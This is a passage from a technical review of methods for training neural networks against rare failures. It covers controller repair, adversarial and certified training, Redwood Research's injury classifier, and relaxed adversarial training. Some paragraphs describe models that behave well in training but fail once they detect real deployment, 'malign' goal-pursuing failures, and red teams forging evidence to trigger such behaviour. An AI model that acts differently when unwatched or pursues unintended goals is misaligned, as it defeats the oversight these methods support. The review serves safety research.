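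Their first test was a pendulum that a controller balances using camera images. If the network overestimates how far the pendulum leans, the controller pushes back harder than necessary. If it underestimates the lean, the controller may do nothing, and the pendulum falls. An ordinary squared-error loss treats the two mistakes as equal. Adding the risk term to the loss raised the average time before the pendulum fell from 234 steps to 492, out of a possible 500. With only 50 training images, choosing them by risk raised it from 152 steps to 500. These results are for the best of five values of α. The other values gave 391 to 489 steps with the risk term and 273 to 438 with the images chosen by risk. Both methods did worst at the most pessimistic setting. Corso and colleagues suggest that if the calculation always assumes the worst, failure looks unavoidable everywhere and accuracy no longer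 seems to matter.

The aircraft experiment used a detector with 7.2 million weights, trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. To get a usable gradient, the loss used the detector's confidence score instead of its yes-or-no decision, interpolating between the risk if it sees the plane and the risk if it misses it. Three detectors were trained with each method and tested in 1,000 simulated encounters. A near mid-air collision was defined as the two aircraft coming within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally. Compared with the baseline, choosing the training images by risk reduced these events by 33%, the new loss alone reduced them slightly, and the two together reduced them by 37%.

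Corso and colleagues report a 37% reduction in collision risk. The result covers only encounters in which both planes flew in straight lines, nearly head-on, and would have had a near collision if neither had acted.

The detectors hardly improved on average. On ordinary images, recall rose from 38% for the baseline to 39% with both methods, and precision rose from 78% to 79%. The gain came from detecting the other plane when missing it was most dangerous. Ordinary adversarial training would have had to find encounters that ended badly, whereas the risk function needs no examples of failure. It does need a controller and a model of the world simple enough for dynamic programming on a grid, and here the state was a few numbers, such as relative altitude and time to collision. Corso and colleagues took the rate of future misses from the baseline detector, so that rate is out of date once the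 detector is retrained.

### Sampling the failures and repairing against them

Dawson and Fan deal with outdated failures by alternating between the two steps. They start with a simulator, a cost for each run and a known distribution *D* over conditions the designer can't control, such as wind. Each round goes as follows:

1. Sample new versions of the design or policy, favouring those with a low average cost on the current set of failures.
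2. Sample a new set of conditions that are both likely under *D* and costly for the best version.

Each sampler is a random walk, which gradients can guide if the simulator is differentiable. The samplers draw conditions with probability proportional to *D* × exp(cost). An adversary chooses the same weighting under the tilted loss at τ = 1, so training on the average loss over these samples would follow the gradient of the tilted loss. The procedure therefore has an implicit tail objective, but it never computes an estimate *p̂*.

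The objective depends on the units of the cost. In a follow-up, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, changed the weight so that it stops growing once a run counts as a failure, and only the safe runs lose weight, according to how far they are from failing. Take the earlier example of a margin with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, let the cost be minus the margin, and treat the cut-off as sharp:

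| Weight | Units of cost | Share of samples that fail | Average margin of the samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential in the cost | Original | 0.003% | 4 |
| Exponential in the cost | Ten times finer | Almost 100% | −5 |
| Constant for failures | Original | 0.003% | 4 |
| Constant for failures | Ten times finer | 50% | 0 |

In the original units, both methods would train almost entirely on safe runs. In the finer units, the first would train on failures far more extreme than a typical one (whose margin is about −0.2), while the second would sample evenly from both sides of the boundary. The average of the second weight over *D* is an upper bound on *p*. In the finer units it is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, about twice *p*. A developer could minimise this average directly, though neither paper does.

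Dawson and Fan tested their sampling method on simulated systems, including drone formations, robots searching for other robots, and power grids. They compared it with training on random conditions and with an adversarial method that alternated between finding failures and fixing them by gradient descent. After training, they ran each design on 100,000 random conditions to check whether the predicted failures covered the real tail of bad outcomes. For drone formations and power grids, both baselines appeared to have fixed every failure they predicted, but the random tests revealed a long tail of severe cases. The sampling method accurately predicted how severe the worst cases would be, and its power-grid designs had a much lighter tail than the baselines' designs.

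In RADIUM, Dawson and colleagues extended the method to neural networks that use camera images, with up to 266,000 weights. The hardware test was a car one-tenth of normal size, driven by a policy trained and repaired only in simulation:

| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 runs on the real car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

They describe the repaired policy as five times safer, but on the real car this compares five failures with one. If the two policies were equally safe, a difference at least this large in the repaired policy's favour would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. The sevenfold drop in simulation is much stronger evidence of an improvement, but only in the simulator.

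### Driving policies and their adversaries since 2025

Recent work on self-driving cars repeats the search for failures during training. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), a generator makes traffic scenarios that lower the driving policy's reward, and reinforcement learning updates the policy to raise it. The generator always targets the latest version of the policy, which prevents the policy from overfitting to a fixed set of scenarios.

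An adversary that only tries to cause crashes will sometimes create situations that no driver could survive, and the policy learns nothing useful from these. Corso and colleagues give almost no weight to a plane two seconds from collision for the same reason. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) generates only scenarios that the policy could solve and chooses them by how much the policy can learn from them. The resulting policy crashed in 11.80% of normal scenarios and 31.37% of adversarial ones. Compared with plain adversarial training, it had a 26% lower crash rate and needed 59% as many training steps to reach the safety target. Crash rates this high are easy to measure by plain sampling, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures with probabilities of 10⁻⁵ or below.

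*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) starts from recorded drives instead. It turns ordinary scenes into realistic near-collisions and adds examples of how to avoid the crash, which give each failure the label it would otherwise lack. UniAD, one of the two driving systems tested, predicted much better trajectories after this training but improved only modestly when it controlled the car in simulation. Unlike in a prediction test, each error the system makes while driving changes what it sees next.

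### When a repair breaks something else

A controller's weights affect its behaviour in every situation, so fixing one failure can cause another. Lu and colleagues measured this on the underwater vehicle. They divided its possible starting positions and headings into 2,000 small regions and applied a formal verifier, a program that can prove that a controller meets its specification from every point in a region. The verifier sometimes fails to prove that a safe region is safe. Before the repair, it proved 141 regions safe. The researchers sampled 100 starting points per region and found failures in 896 others. The remaining 963 had neither a proof nor a known failure.

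Their repair method makes random changes to the weights and mostly keeps those that raise the robustness score in a failing region. To protect the regions that already have a proof, it adds the average logarithm of their scores to the objective. The logarithm falls steeply as a score approaches zero (from 0.7 at a score of 2 to −6.9 at 0.001), which discourages changes that bring safe runs close to failure. The method also rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail. They compared it with the same search without protection, on the underwater vehicle and on a task in which a car has to climb a hill:

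| Task and method | Failing regions repaired | Proven regions that lost their proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underwater vehicle, no protection | 730 of 896 | 9 of 141 |
| Underwater vehicle, protection | 730 of 896 | 0 of 141 |
| Hill climb, no protection | 189 of 523 | 29 of 366 |
| Hill climb, protection | 123 of 523 | 0 of 366 |

Protection left no additional regions unrepaired on the first task, but it left 66 more unrepaired on the second. A region that loses its proof may still be safe, so the last column shows only possible new failures. Lu and colleagues also tried gradient ascent with the same protection, but at all three step sizes they tested, it found no update that left every protected run safe.

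Retraining gets harder when the requirements keep changing. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) added obstacles one after another in four control tasks. Retraining the whole network often became infeasible, while repairs limited to the part of the state space that each obstacle affected restored safety for every obstacle within the time allowed.

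Kresse and colleagues repair controllers without retraining them. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and choose one action for each cell. It computes every state the system could reach, and when that set includes an unsafe state, it looks for a safer action in the cell one step earlier. If no action there is good enough, it goes back another step. It changes only the cells that need a new action, then resumes verification from the earliest step the change affects. ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated control tasks. When it cannot find a safe solution, it returns the result as unknown. If the mathematical model of the system is correct, a repaired controller is safe from every starting state in the specified set for the period verified.

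### Searching again, and what the search misses

Repeating the search after each repair is the minimum protection against failures that have moved. Dawson and colleagues warn that a developer who tests only on the old failures may wrongly conclude that the system is safe. The main studies differ in how they checked:

| Study | Did they search again after retraining? | Final check |
| --- | --- | --- |
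| Dreossi and colleagues | Yes, after every round, though they abandoned the last search | Newly found failures and 750 ordinary images |
| Corso and colleagues | No | 1,000 simulated encounters |
| Dawson and Fan | Yes, in every round | 100,000 random conditions |
| Dawson and colleagues | Yes, in every round | 1,000 random conditions, and 20 runs on the small car |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes, they rescored sampled starting points after each repair | Formal verification of every region |
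| Kresse and colleagues | Yes, verification resumed after each change | Formal verification |

Repeated searches can still miss failures, because an optimiser that follows the score downhill tends to end at the same one each time. A policy trained on many copies of one failure learns little about the others. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for testing AI-based systems, distinguishes samplers that ignore earlier results, which produce varied failures, from those that learn from earlier results, which produce similar failures efficiently. A lack of variety may explain why, in the squeezeDet experiment, the search that concentrated on its earlier successes gave the smallest gain in recall. RADIUM is designed to keep its failures varied by starting from ordinary conditions and moving gradually towards those that cause failures.

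Random tests provide an independent check because they do not depend on which cases the search explored. They revealed the long tails that both of Dawson and Fan's baselines had missed. But by the 3/*n* bound, *p* could still be as high as about 3 × 10⁻⁵ after 100,000 tests without a failure.

Simulated tests cannot reveal failures that the simulator leaves out. Dawson and colleagues give loose cables and lost data packets as examples. Errors in the simulator's physics can also make the estimated failure probability too low. The original policy on the small car failed almost six times as often in reality as in simulation, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A policy can also learn to rely on quirks of the simulator, which is a Goodhart effect. Dawson and colleagues suggest that the noise in their sampling makes this less likely, but they did not test it separately. The later section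 on flawed estimators covers the general problem.

Training on failures can also make ordinary performance worse. Dawson and Fan's power-grid designs cost more to run in good conditions than the baselines did, and training on random conditions sometimes gave a lower average cost than their method. They suggest training on a mixture of failures and ordinary cases. RADIUM penalises changes that move the policy far from the original, yet in one highway task the repaired policy avoided the risky manoeuvre of overtaking two other cars, which it was supposed to perform. That is probably the right choice on a crowded road, but a policy can lower its failure rate by doing less of its job, so the developer has to measure task performance alongside the robustness score.

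## Penalties on an input region compared with training on adversarial examples

The retraining loops for controllers alternate between finding failures and fixing them. Research on image classifiers has a standard formula for the same idea, which makes it easier to see which failures a search can miss.

### Training on the worst point that a search finds

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues consider an attacker who changes an image slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. They train the network by solving a min-max problem:

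minimise over θ: E[ maximum over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct label and *L* is the loss. The change δ comes from a set *S*, which usually contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount. The inner maximisation finds the change to each image that raises the loss most, as an attacker would try to do. The developer's task is the outer minimisation, choosing weights θ that keep the loss low under these worst changes. If the loss were low under the true worst change, no allowed change could fool the network on that image.

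Nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network in reasonable time, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point in *S*.
2. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has moved too far, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat several times, then train on the resulting image with its original label.

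Projected gradient descent (PGD) can reach a loss below the true maximum. Madry et al. started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, but concede that isolated points with higher losses could exist. If a failure occupied three millionths of the allowed perturbations and gradients didn't lead towards it, there would be about a 74% chance that all 100,000 random starts missed it.

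The best networks in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", which were trained on adversarial examples, correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset under the strongest attacks tested.

### Four ways to penalise the same set of inputs

Suppose *S* contains a million equally likely points and the model fails on three of them. Let the loss be 1 at a failing point and 0 elsewhere. The true worst case is then total failure, and the failing share is 3 × 10⁻⁶. A developer could train the model to lower any of four quantities:

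| Quantity | Three points fail | One point fails | No point fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss at the worst point found, when the search tests 100,000 different points at random | 1 with probability 27%, otherwise 0 | 1 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Sound upper bound on the loss anywhere in *S* | 1 | 1 | 0 if the proof succeeds, otherwise 1 |
| Share of *S* that fails | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
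| Average loss over the worst 1% of *S* (CVaR) | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

Ordinary adversarial training trains on the worst point its search finds. In 73% of searches it finds no failure, so there is nothing to correct. When it does find one, training on that point may or may not fix the other two failures.

If a sound upper bound reaches zero, the failure probability is zero under every input distribution on *S*, so the developer does not have to guess which inputs users or attackers will choose. But the bound can stay at 1 after all three failures are gone, and training then keeps changing a model that is already safe.

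The failing share is the failure probability *p* for inputs drawn uniformly from *S*. It falls with every repair, whereas the true worst-case loss stays at 1 until the last failure is gone. The failing share is a suitable measure for a developer who worries about accidents. But an attacker who can pick any point needs only one failure, so reducing three failures to one barely hinders them.

CVaR, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of *S*, depends on that fraction. Over the worst millionth it equals the true worst case, and over the worst 1% it is a hundred times the share of points that fail. An estimate from sampled points has the same weakness as the search for adversarial examples, because it is zero if the sample contains no failures.

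### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a sound upper bound by tracking the lowest and highest values that each number inside the network could take. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training, which aims to produce networks that a program can prove are robust.

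A small network from *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) by Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues shows how it works. The network has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and one adjustable weight *w*. Two hidden units, *a* and *b*, each compute *x* + *w* and replace a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The first output is *a* + 1. The second is *b* − *a*, which is always zero because the two units are identical. With *w* = 0.5, the ranges are:

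| Quantity | True range | Range from IBP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input *x* | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| *x* + *w* | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| *a* and *b*, after the ReLU | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| First output, *a* + 1 | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 2.5 |
| Second output, *b* − *a* | 0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |

The last range is too wide because IBP subtracts the lowest *a* from the highest *b* without accounting for the link between them. In practice, programs store each range as a centre and a radius. A layer multiplies the centres by its weights and the radii by the absolute values of its weights. Here each unit has centre 0.75 and radius 0.75, so the second output has centre 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 and radius 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5.

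A region penalty can remove rare failures in the first output without any failing example. Suppose the possible inputs are a million evenly spaced values from −0.999999 to 0.999999, and a failure is a first output above 2.499994. Exactly three inputs fail: 0.999995, 0.999997 and 0.999999. A test of 1,000 random inputs would find at least one of them about 0.3% of the time. IBP gives an upper bound of 2.5, which is over the limit, so a penalty on the excess has a usable gradient in *w*. Lowering *w* by 0.000006 brings the bound down to the limit and removes all three failures. PGD would also find these failures from any start above −0.5, but from a lower start it would not move, because both hidden units are off and the gradient is zero.

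The second output shows that the penalty can reduce a network's ability without making it safer. If a second output above 1 counts as a failure, the failure probability is zero throughout training. But the IBP bound starts at 1.5, so the penalty lowers *w* from 0.5 to 0, where the bound reaches 1. The hidden units then respond to half of inputs instead of 75%. If the limit were zero, training would have to lower *w* to −1, where the hidden units never activate and the network's output doesn't depend on its input.

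A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Basic certified training computes the ordinary loss using the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes a version that bounds the difference between the correct class's score and each of the others.

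### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Other methods track linear relations between the numbers in a network as well as their ranges, which usually gives tighter bounds. One would expect training on a tighter bound to work better. Jovanović and colleagues compared five kinds of bound and found the opposite. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, by the share of images each bound could certify over a range of attack strengths. They then trained a new network with each bound and measured how many test images the same bound could certify:

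| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Certified on handwritten digits | Certified on CIFAR-10 | Jumps as weights change? | Highly sensitive to weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | No | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | Yes | No |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | Yes | Yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | No | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Ran out of memory | Yes | Yes |

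None of the tighter bounds consistently beat IBP across four datasets. One narrowly beat it in a single setting, 41.1% to 40.4%.

The cause must be the training process. Jovanović and colleagues prove that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound would always do at least as well, because it certifies every network and input that the looser one does. Gradient descent is imperfect, and they identify two properties that make optimisation harder.

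One difficulty is that a bound can jump when the weights change slightly. On the tiny network, hBox handles the second output like IBP until both hidden units are certain to be on, which happens at *w* = 1. Its lower bound is therefore nearly −2 just below *w* = 1 and exactly 0, the true value, from there on. If training to raise this bound starts at *w* = 0.9, the bound rises locally as *w* decreases, so gradient descent moves *w* away from 1, where the bound would have reached 0.

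The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If training shifts the first layer's weights along a straight line, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly, while CROWN's and DeepZ's bounds change as ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow with every layer. For a network with three weight layers of 100 units each, the upper limit on the degree is 60,000, though the actual degree may be lower. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

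To study jumps separately from tightness, Jovanović and colleagues weakened IBP. Widening every range by 1 before each ReLU lowered the certified share of digits from about 85% to 80.0%. They then tried a tighter version in which the amount of widening jumped as the weights changed. With few jumps it reached 81.8%, a little better than the smooth version. With a thousand times as many jumps it averaged 57.0% and varied widely between runs. Frequent jumps can therefore lower the certified share by much more than tightness raises it. They also modified the bounds that are tighter than IBP to remove jumps or sensitivity, but this usually worsened another property, and no modified bound beat IBP.

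Later work supports the explanation. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps. It tests two ways of doing this, and both improved training with tight bounds. One works even with bounds that have no gradient, and the other scales better to larger networks.

The same problem could affect an estimate of *p*. These experiments suggest checking how smoothly each estimator changes with the weights, as well as how accurate it is, before choosing one to train against. The evidence comes from small image classifiers, and nobody knows whether the ranking would be the same for large language models.

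### Allowing a small share of failures

Requiring safety at every point of *S* usually lowers accuracy. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues require it only for most points. They choose a tolerance ρ and replace the maximum loss over *S* with the lowest level that the loss exceeds for at most a share ρ of random changes. If three of a million points fail, a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ ignores them, while a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ counts the image as a failure.

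This level is hard to optimise, so they instead minimise the CVaR over the worst fraction ρ, which is never lower than the level. They use the threshold formula for CVaR from the earlier section, but here the tail consists of random changes to one image, and the objective averages the CVaR over images.

Their theory explains why tolerating a few failures helps so much. They study linear classifiers that separate two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points in *d* dimensions. For any fixed positive tolerance, the accuracy lost to robustness shrinks like 1/√*d*, but at zero tolerance it doesn't shrink. In this model, nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from eliminating the last few failures, which a random sample would miss but an attacker would exploit.

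On CIFAR-10, where each pixel could change by 8/255 of its full range, the results were:

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD attack | Images with at least 99% of random changes classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

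Probabilistically robust learning kept almost all of the clean accuracy and did best under random changes, but PGD found a failing change for nearly every image. Robey and colleagues tested each image with 100 random changes, so readers can't tell from the last column whether one in a thousand or one in a million changes to an image would cause a failure.

*PRBench* (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reached a less favourable verdict after testing 229 models on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training beat the methods designed for random changes, even on random changes. Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies count. Robey and colleagues' code includes images that the model already misclassifies without any change, and *PRBench* leaves them out. Multiplying its figures by clean accuracy gives approximately the share of all images that pass:

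| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the AutoAttack test suite | Passing the 99% test, among correctly classified images | Passing the 99% test, among all images (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 85% |
| Random noise added to images | 94.17% | 0% | 94.90% | 89% |
| CVaR over random changes | 89.91% | 0% | 92.56% | 83% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82% |
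| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 85% |

Training on images with random noise, the simplest method, did best in the last column, which is the more useful one for a developer who cares about the total number of errors. The column before it is better for finding out how often noise breaks an answer that was right. Adversarial training does better on both measures when the changes to the image are larger. When pixels could change about four times as much as in training, PGD-trained models kept the right answer 94.85% of the time, against 70.48% for models trained on random noise and 68.27% for CVaR.

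AT-PR combines the two approaches. It runs PGD from several starting points, measures the size of the failure region around each result, and trains on the result with the largest region. Each pass through the data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for ordinary training.

Adversarial training also generalized less well to new images. With PGD, accuracy under attack was 25 points higher on training images than on test images, and accuracy under small random changes was 11 points higher. With CVaR, the gap in accuracy under random changes was about 4 points. If the same holds for rare failures, a low *p̂* on the training inputs may understate the failure rate on new ones.

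A more recent attempt, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), starts from a lower bound on the chance that a random change does no harm. The bound looks complicated, but its terms cancel to a simple one:

failing share ≤ (average loss under random changes) / (smallest loss at any failure).

This is Markov's inequality, and it gives a loose bound when failures are rare. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69 under the standard loss for classifiers. If a million points include three failures and the others each have a loss of 0.01, the bound on the failing share is about 1.4%, nearly five thousand times the true share. Almost all of the average loss comes from correctly classified points, so lowering it mostly means making the model more confident on those points.

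The method generates failing or nearly failing images with noisy gradient ascent, then reweights them so that extreme ones count less. With exact weights, this would be importance sampling, and the gradient would approach the gradient of the average loss under random changes. The practical version uses much more uniform weights. In the paper's example setting, a difference of 5 in the loss changes an image's weight by only about half a percent, so the training is very close to unweighted adversarial training.

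On CIFAR-10, with a standard ResNet-18 network, the method's clean accuracy was 82.44%, compared with 82.00% for PGD training. Compared with PGD training, the method raised accuracy under the largest random noise tested from 77.03% to 80.62%, but lowered accuracy under PGD attack from 45.80% to 32.53%. The reweighting itself added between 0 and about 3 points under the largest noise. That seems a lot for nearly equal weights, and some of it may be variation between runs. At the smallest noise level, the method failed on 4.5% of noisy images and PGD training on 4.7%. Both rates are far above those that are too low to measure by plain sampling.

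### Redwood Research's attempt at very high reliability

Images have a natural set of small changes, but a language model can fail on any text. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried ordinary adversarial training in this open setting. Their language model continued stories by one sentence, and they defined a failure as a continuation in which a character is injured. They trained a separate classifier to detect and reject such continuations, so a failure got through only when the classifier missed it.

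The classifier's first training set had 166,210 labelled story excerpts. It then went through three rounds of adversarial training:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to get injuries past the classifier.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, which gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements.

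They then set the classifier to reject any sentence whose injury score was above about 0.2%. This threshold rejected roughly a quarter of harmless excerpts, but the generator could produce a replacement. Human raters preferred the filtered stories 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injuries missed in 100,033 ordinary excerpts, of which 2,447 contained one | 2 | 2 |
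| Harmless excerpts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training made failures about twice as hard to find but had no measurable effect on *p* for ordinary excerpts. The cautious threshold seems to have produced most of the reliability, since the classifier missed only two injuries even before the adversarial rounds. About 3 in 100,000 of the excerpts it accepted contained an injury, which would mean about 30,000 failures in a billion uses. With only two observed failures, the true rate could be several times higher or lower, and a further twofold improvement would have been almost impossible to detect.

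Most examples that fooled the final classifier had also fooled earlier ones, so the repairs don't seem to have created many new problems. The failures that contractors found also became milder, with implied injuries replacing explicit ones. However, the researchers could still find more serious failures by using different strategies, which suggests that the contractors' searches covered only some of the ways the classifier could fail.

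In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for "many nines of reliability". He also explained why they measured both the failure rate and the search time. A model that behaves well only in training might wait to fail until it sees a clear sign that people are really using it, and a search for unusual inputs tests for this. Or it might fail at random, so rarely that a failure is unlikely during training, in which case only the failure rate on ordinary inputs matters.

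To measure very low rates, Ziegler and colleagues suggested using either the splitting method that Webb and colleagues had applied to neural networks or a provable upper bound on the failure rate. They did not train against either.

Of the more recent methods covered so far, RePULSe is closest to Redwood's approach because some of its training prompts were adversarial. Its tests on chat models are similarly limited, since they could only measure failures common enough to appear in the samples.

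## Relaxed adversarial training: searching for distributions instead of single inputs

Redwood's contractors had to write a sentence that slipped past the classifier. The simulator searches and PGD also have to produce an input that causes a failure before training can correct it. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a set of inputs, or a probability distribution over inputs, on which the model might fail. Training then lowers the model's estimated failure probability on that set or distribution.

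### From failing inputs to descriptions of them

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), developed the idea in posts from 2018 and 2019, while he worked at OpenAI. He cared most about what he called malign failures, in which a system keeps acting competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures, such as a confused answer to a strange question, in the worst case.

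He doubted that ordinary adversarial training could reach every malign failure, because each one may take longer to find than the last. In his example, finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so searching a thousand times as long finds only about ten more failures. Meanwhile, the system keeps encountering new situations for as long as people use it. Some failing inputs also depend on future events, so nobody can write them out in full detail during training.

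In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger, who did the research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, describes the proposed solution and extends it. The adversary produces a "pseudo-input", a description such as "an input that contains X". The developer penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description. Christiano wanted pseudo-inputs to meet two conditions:

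- A model can still manage, without too much difficulty, never to behave unacceptably on any of them.
- If the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary can easily find one.

The conditions conflict because looser descriptions make the adversary's job easier, but some are so loose that no model could pass. For example, "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone" describes a failure by definition. Christiano therefore had to restrict which descriptions the adversary may use.

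The standard of acceptable behaviour is deliberately low. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. Christiano hoped that a model which always behaves acceptably and also earns a high average reward would be good enough, and that requiring it to always behave acceptably would not make a hard problem much harder.

### Weighing a description by how likely it is

Hubinger replaced the restriction with a price. Write α for a description and α(*x*) for the statement that input *x* fits it. He approximates the failure probability as

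*p* ≈ maximum over α of Pr[α(*x*)] × Pr[failure given α(*x*)],

with *x* drawn from the inputs the model will meet in use. The penalty is this product for the description that the adversary chooses. For the household assistant, where *p* = 10⁻⁷ and three phrasings trigger the bleach reply, some possible descriptions are:

| Description α | Share of messages that fit | Failure probability among them | Product |
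| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any message | 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| A message about cleaning products | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Phrasing A | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Phrasing C | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |

The product is the probability that a message both fits the description and causes a failure. It never exceeds *p*, and it equals *p* if the description covers every failure. Narrowing the description from any message to cleaning messages leaves the product unchanged but raises the failure probability among messages that fit to one in a thousand, which sampling can measure. The share of messages that fit also replaces Christiano's restriction. Phrasing C causes a failure every time, but it adds little to the penalty because hardly anyone writes it.

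Taking the logarithm of the product gives log Pr[α(*x*)] + log Pr[failure given α(*x*)], and only the second term depends on the model's weights. A gradient step on the logarithm therefore pushes just as hard against a failure in phrasing C as against one in phrasing A. The probability of a description then affects only whether the adversary picks it. Hubinger's penalty uses the product itself, so its gradient would be tiny for rare descriptions.

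The adversary could also pick "an input on which the model fails" as its description, and the product would then be *p*. Hubinger considers dropping the adversary and estimating *p* directly, but gives two reasons for keeping it. The developer can supply useful information through the set of allowed descriptions, and the adversary's success provides a score for training the adversary.

In his scheme, the adversary, the failure check and the probability estimate all come from an amplified version of the model in training, which could be people working with the model's help. An untrustworthy model may therefore make an untrustworthy overseer, which he calls the recursion problem. One remedy is to use an older version that the developer already trusts as the overseer. If it can oversee its successors reliably for about a thousand training steps, the developer can stop just before that limit,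 find the first bad version with a binary search of about ten checks, and restart training from just before it.

Hubinger also wanted the estimated failure probability to stay high until evidence brings it down, so that opaque models are penalised. That makes it hard for a bad model to pass, but it also requires a good model to be transparent enough to convince the overseer. He thought the approach depended most on whether a model could be that transparent and still perform competitively.

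### The training loop

Mark Xu's 2024 post on tail risk for the Alignment Research Center replaces verbal descriptions with probability distributions. A red team, meaning a group of people or programs that tries to make a model fail, turns random choices into inputs. It therefore already defines a distribution *D*. Instead of running this process and hoping for a failure, the developer can ask how likely it is to produce one. The full loop is:

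1. The developer fixes a catastrophe detector *C*, which flags the outputs that must never occur.
2. An adversary proposes a distribution *D*. It might start as a language model asked to write messages on which the assistant could misbehave.
3. An estimator computes log *p̂*, the estimated log-probability that *C* flags the model's output on an input from *D*.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to lower log *p̂* and the ordinary task loss together.
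5. The adversary searches again for a distribution that raises log *p̂* on the new model.

As a formula, the developer solves

minimise over θ: *L*(θ) + λ × maximum over *D* of log *p̂*(θ, *D*),

where *D* ranges over the distributions that the adversary can propose. This has the same min-max form as PGD training, with a distribution in place of a changed image. In the simplest version that the Center describes, *D* is a normal distribution over inputs. The adversary adjusts its mean and covariance to raise the estimated probability, and training adjusts the model to lower it.

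Searching over distributions helps even when the adversary cannot find a failing input. Hilton gives the example of a red team that tries to convince a model that the year is 2032 by showing it forged newspaper articles. The forgeries fail if they name an implausible president, so the red team randomises the name and other details it cannot guess. Suppose the model checks three details, the red team has a list of 1,000 plausible values for each, and only one value on each list would convince the model. The failure probability on the randomised distribution is then 10⁻⁹, so a million random forgeries have about a 0.1% chance of including a convincing one. An estimator that could detect from the model's internals that all three checks must pass would still give roughly the correct probability.

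The adversary could then improve its distribution step by step. Cutting the list of presidents to 20 likely candidates would raise the failure probability fiftyfold, to 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the improvement would immediately appear in log *p̂*. A search over single articles gets no such feedback, because an article with even one wrong detail appears not to trigger the behaviour at all. Log *p̂* therefore gives graded feedback for language models, as the robustness score does for controllers.

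The loop offers something new only if the estimator in step 3 needs no failing example, because lowering an importance-sampling estimate is nearly the same as ordinary adversarial training. The next section discusses whether anyone can build such an estimator.

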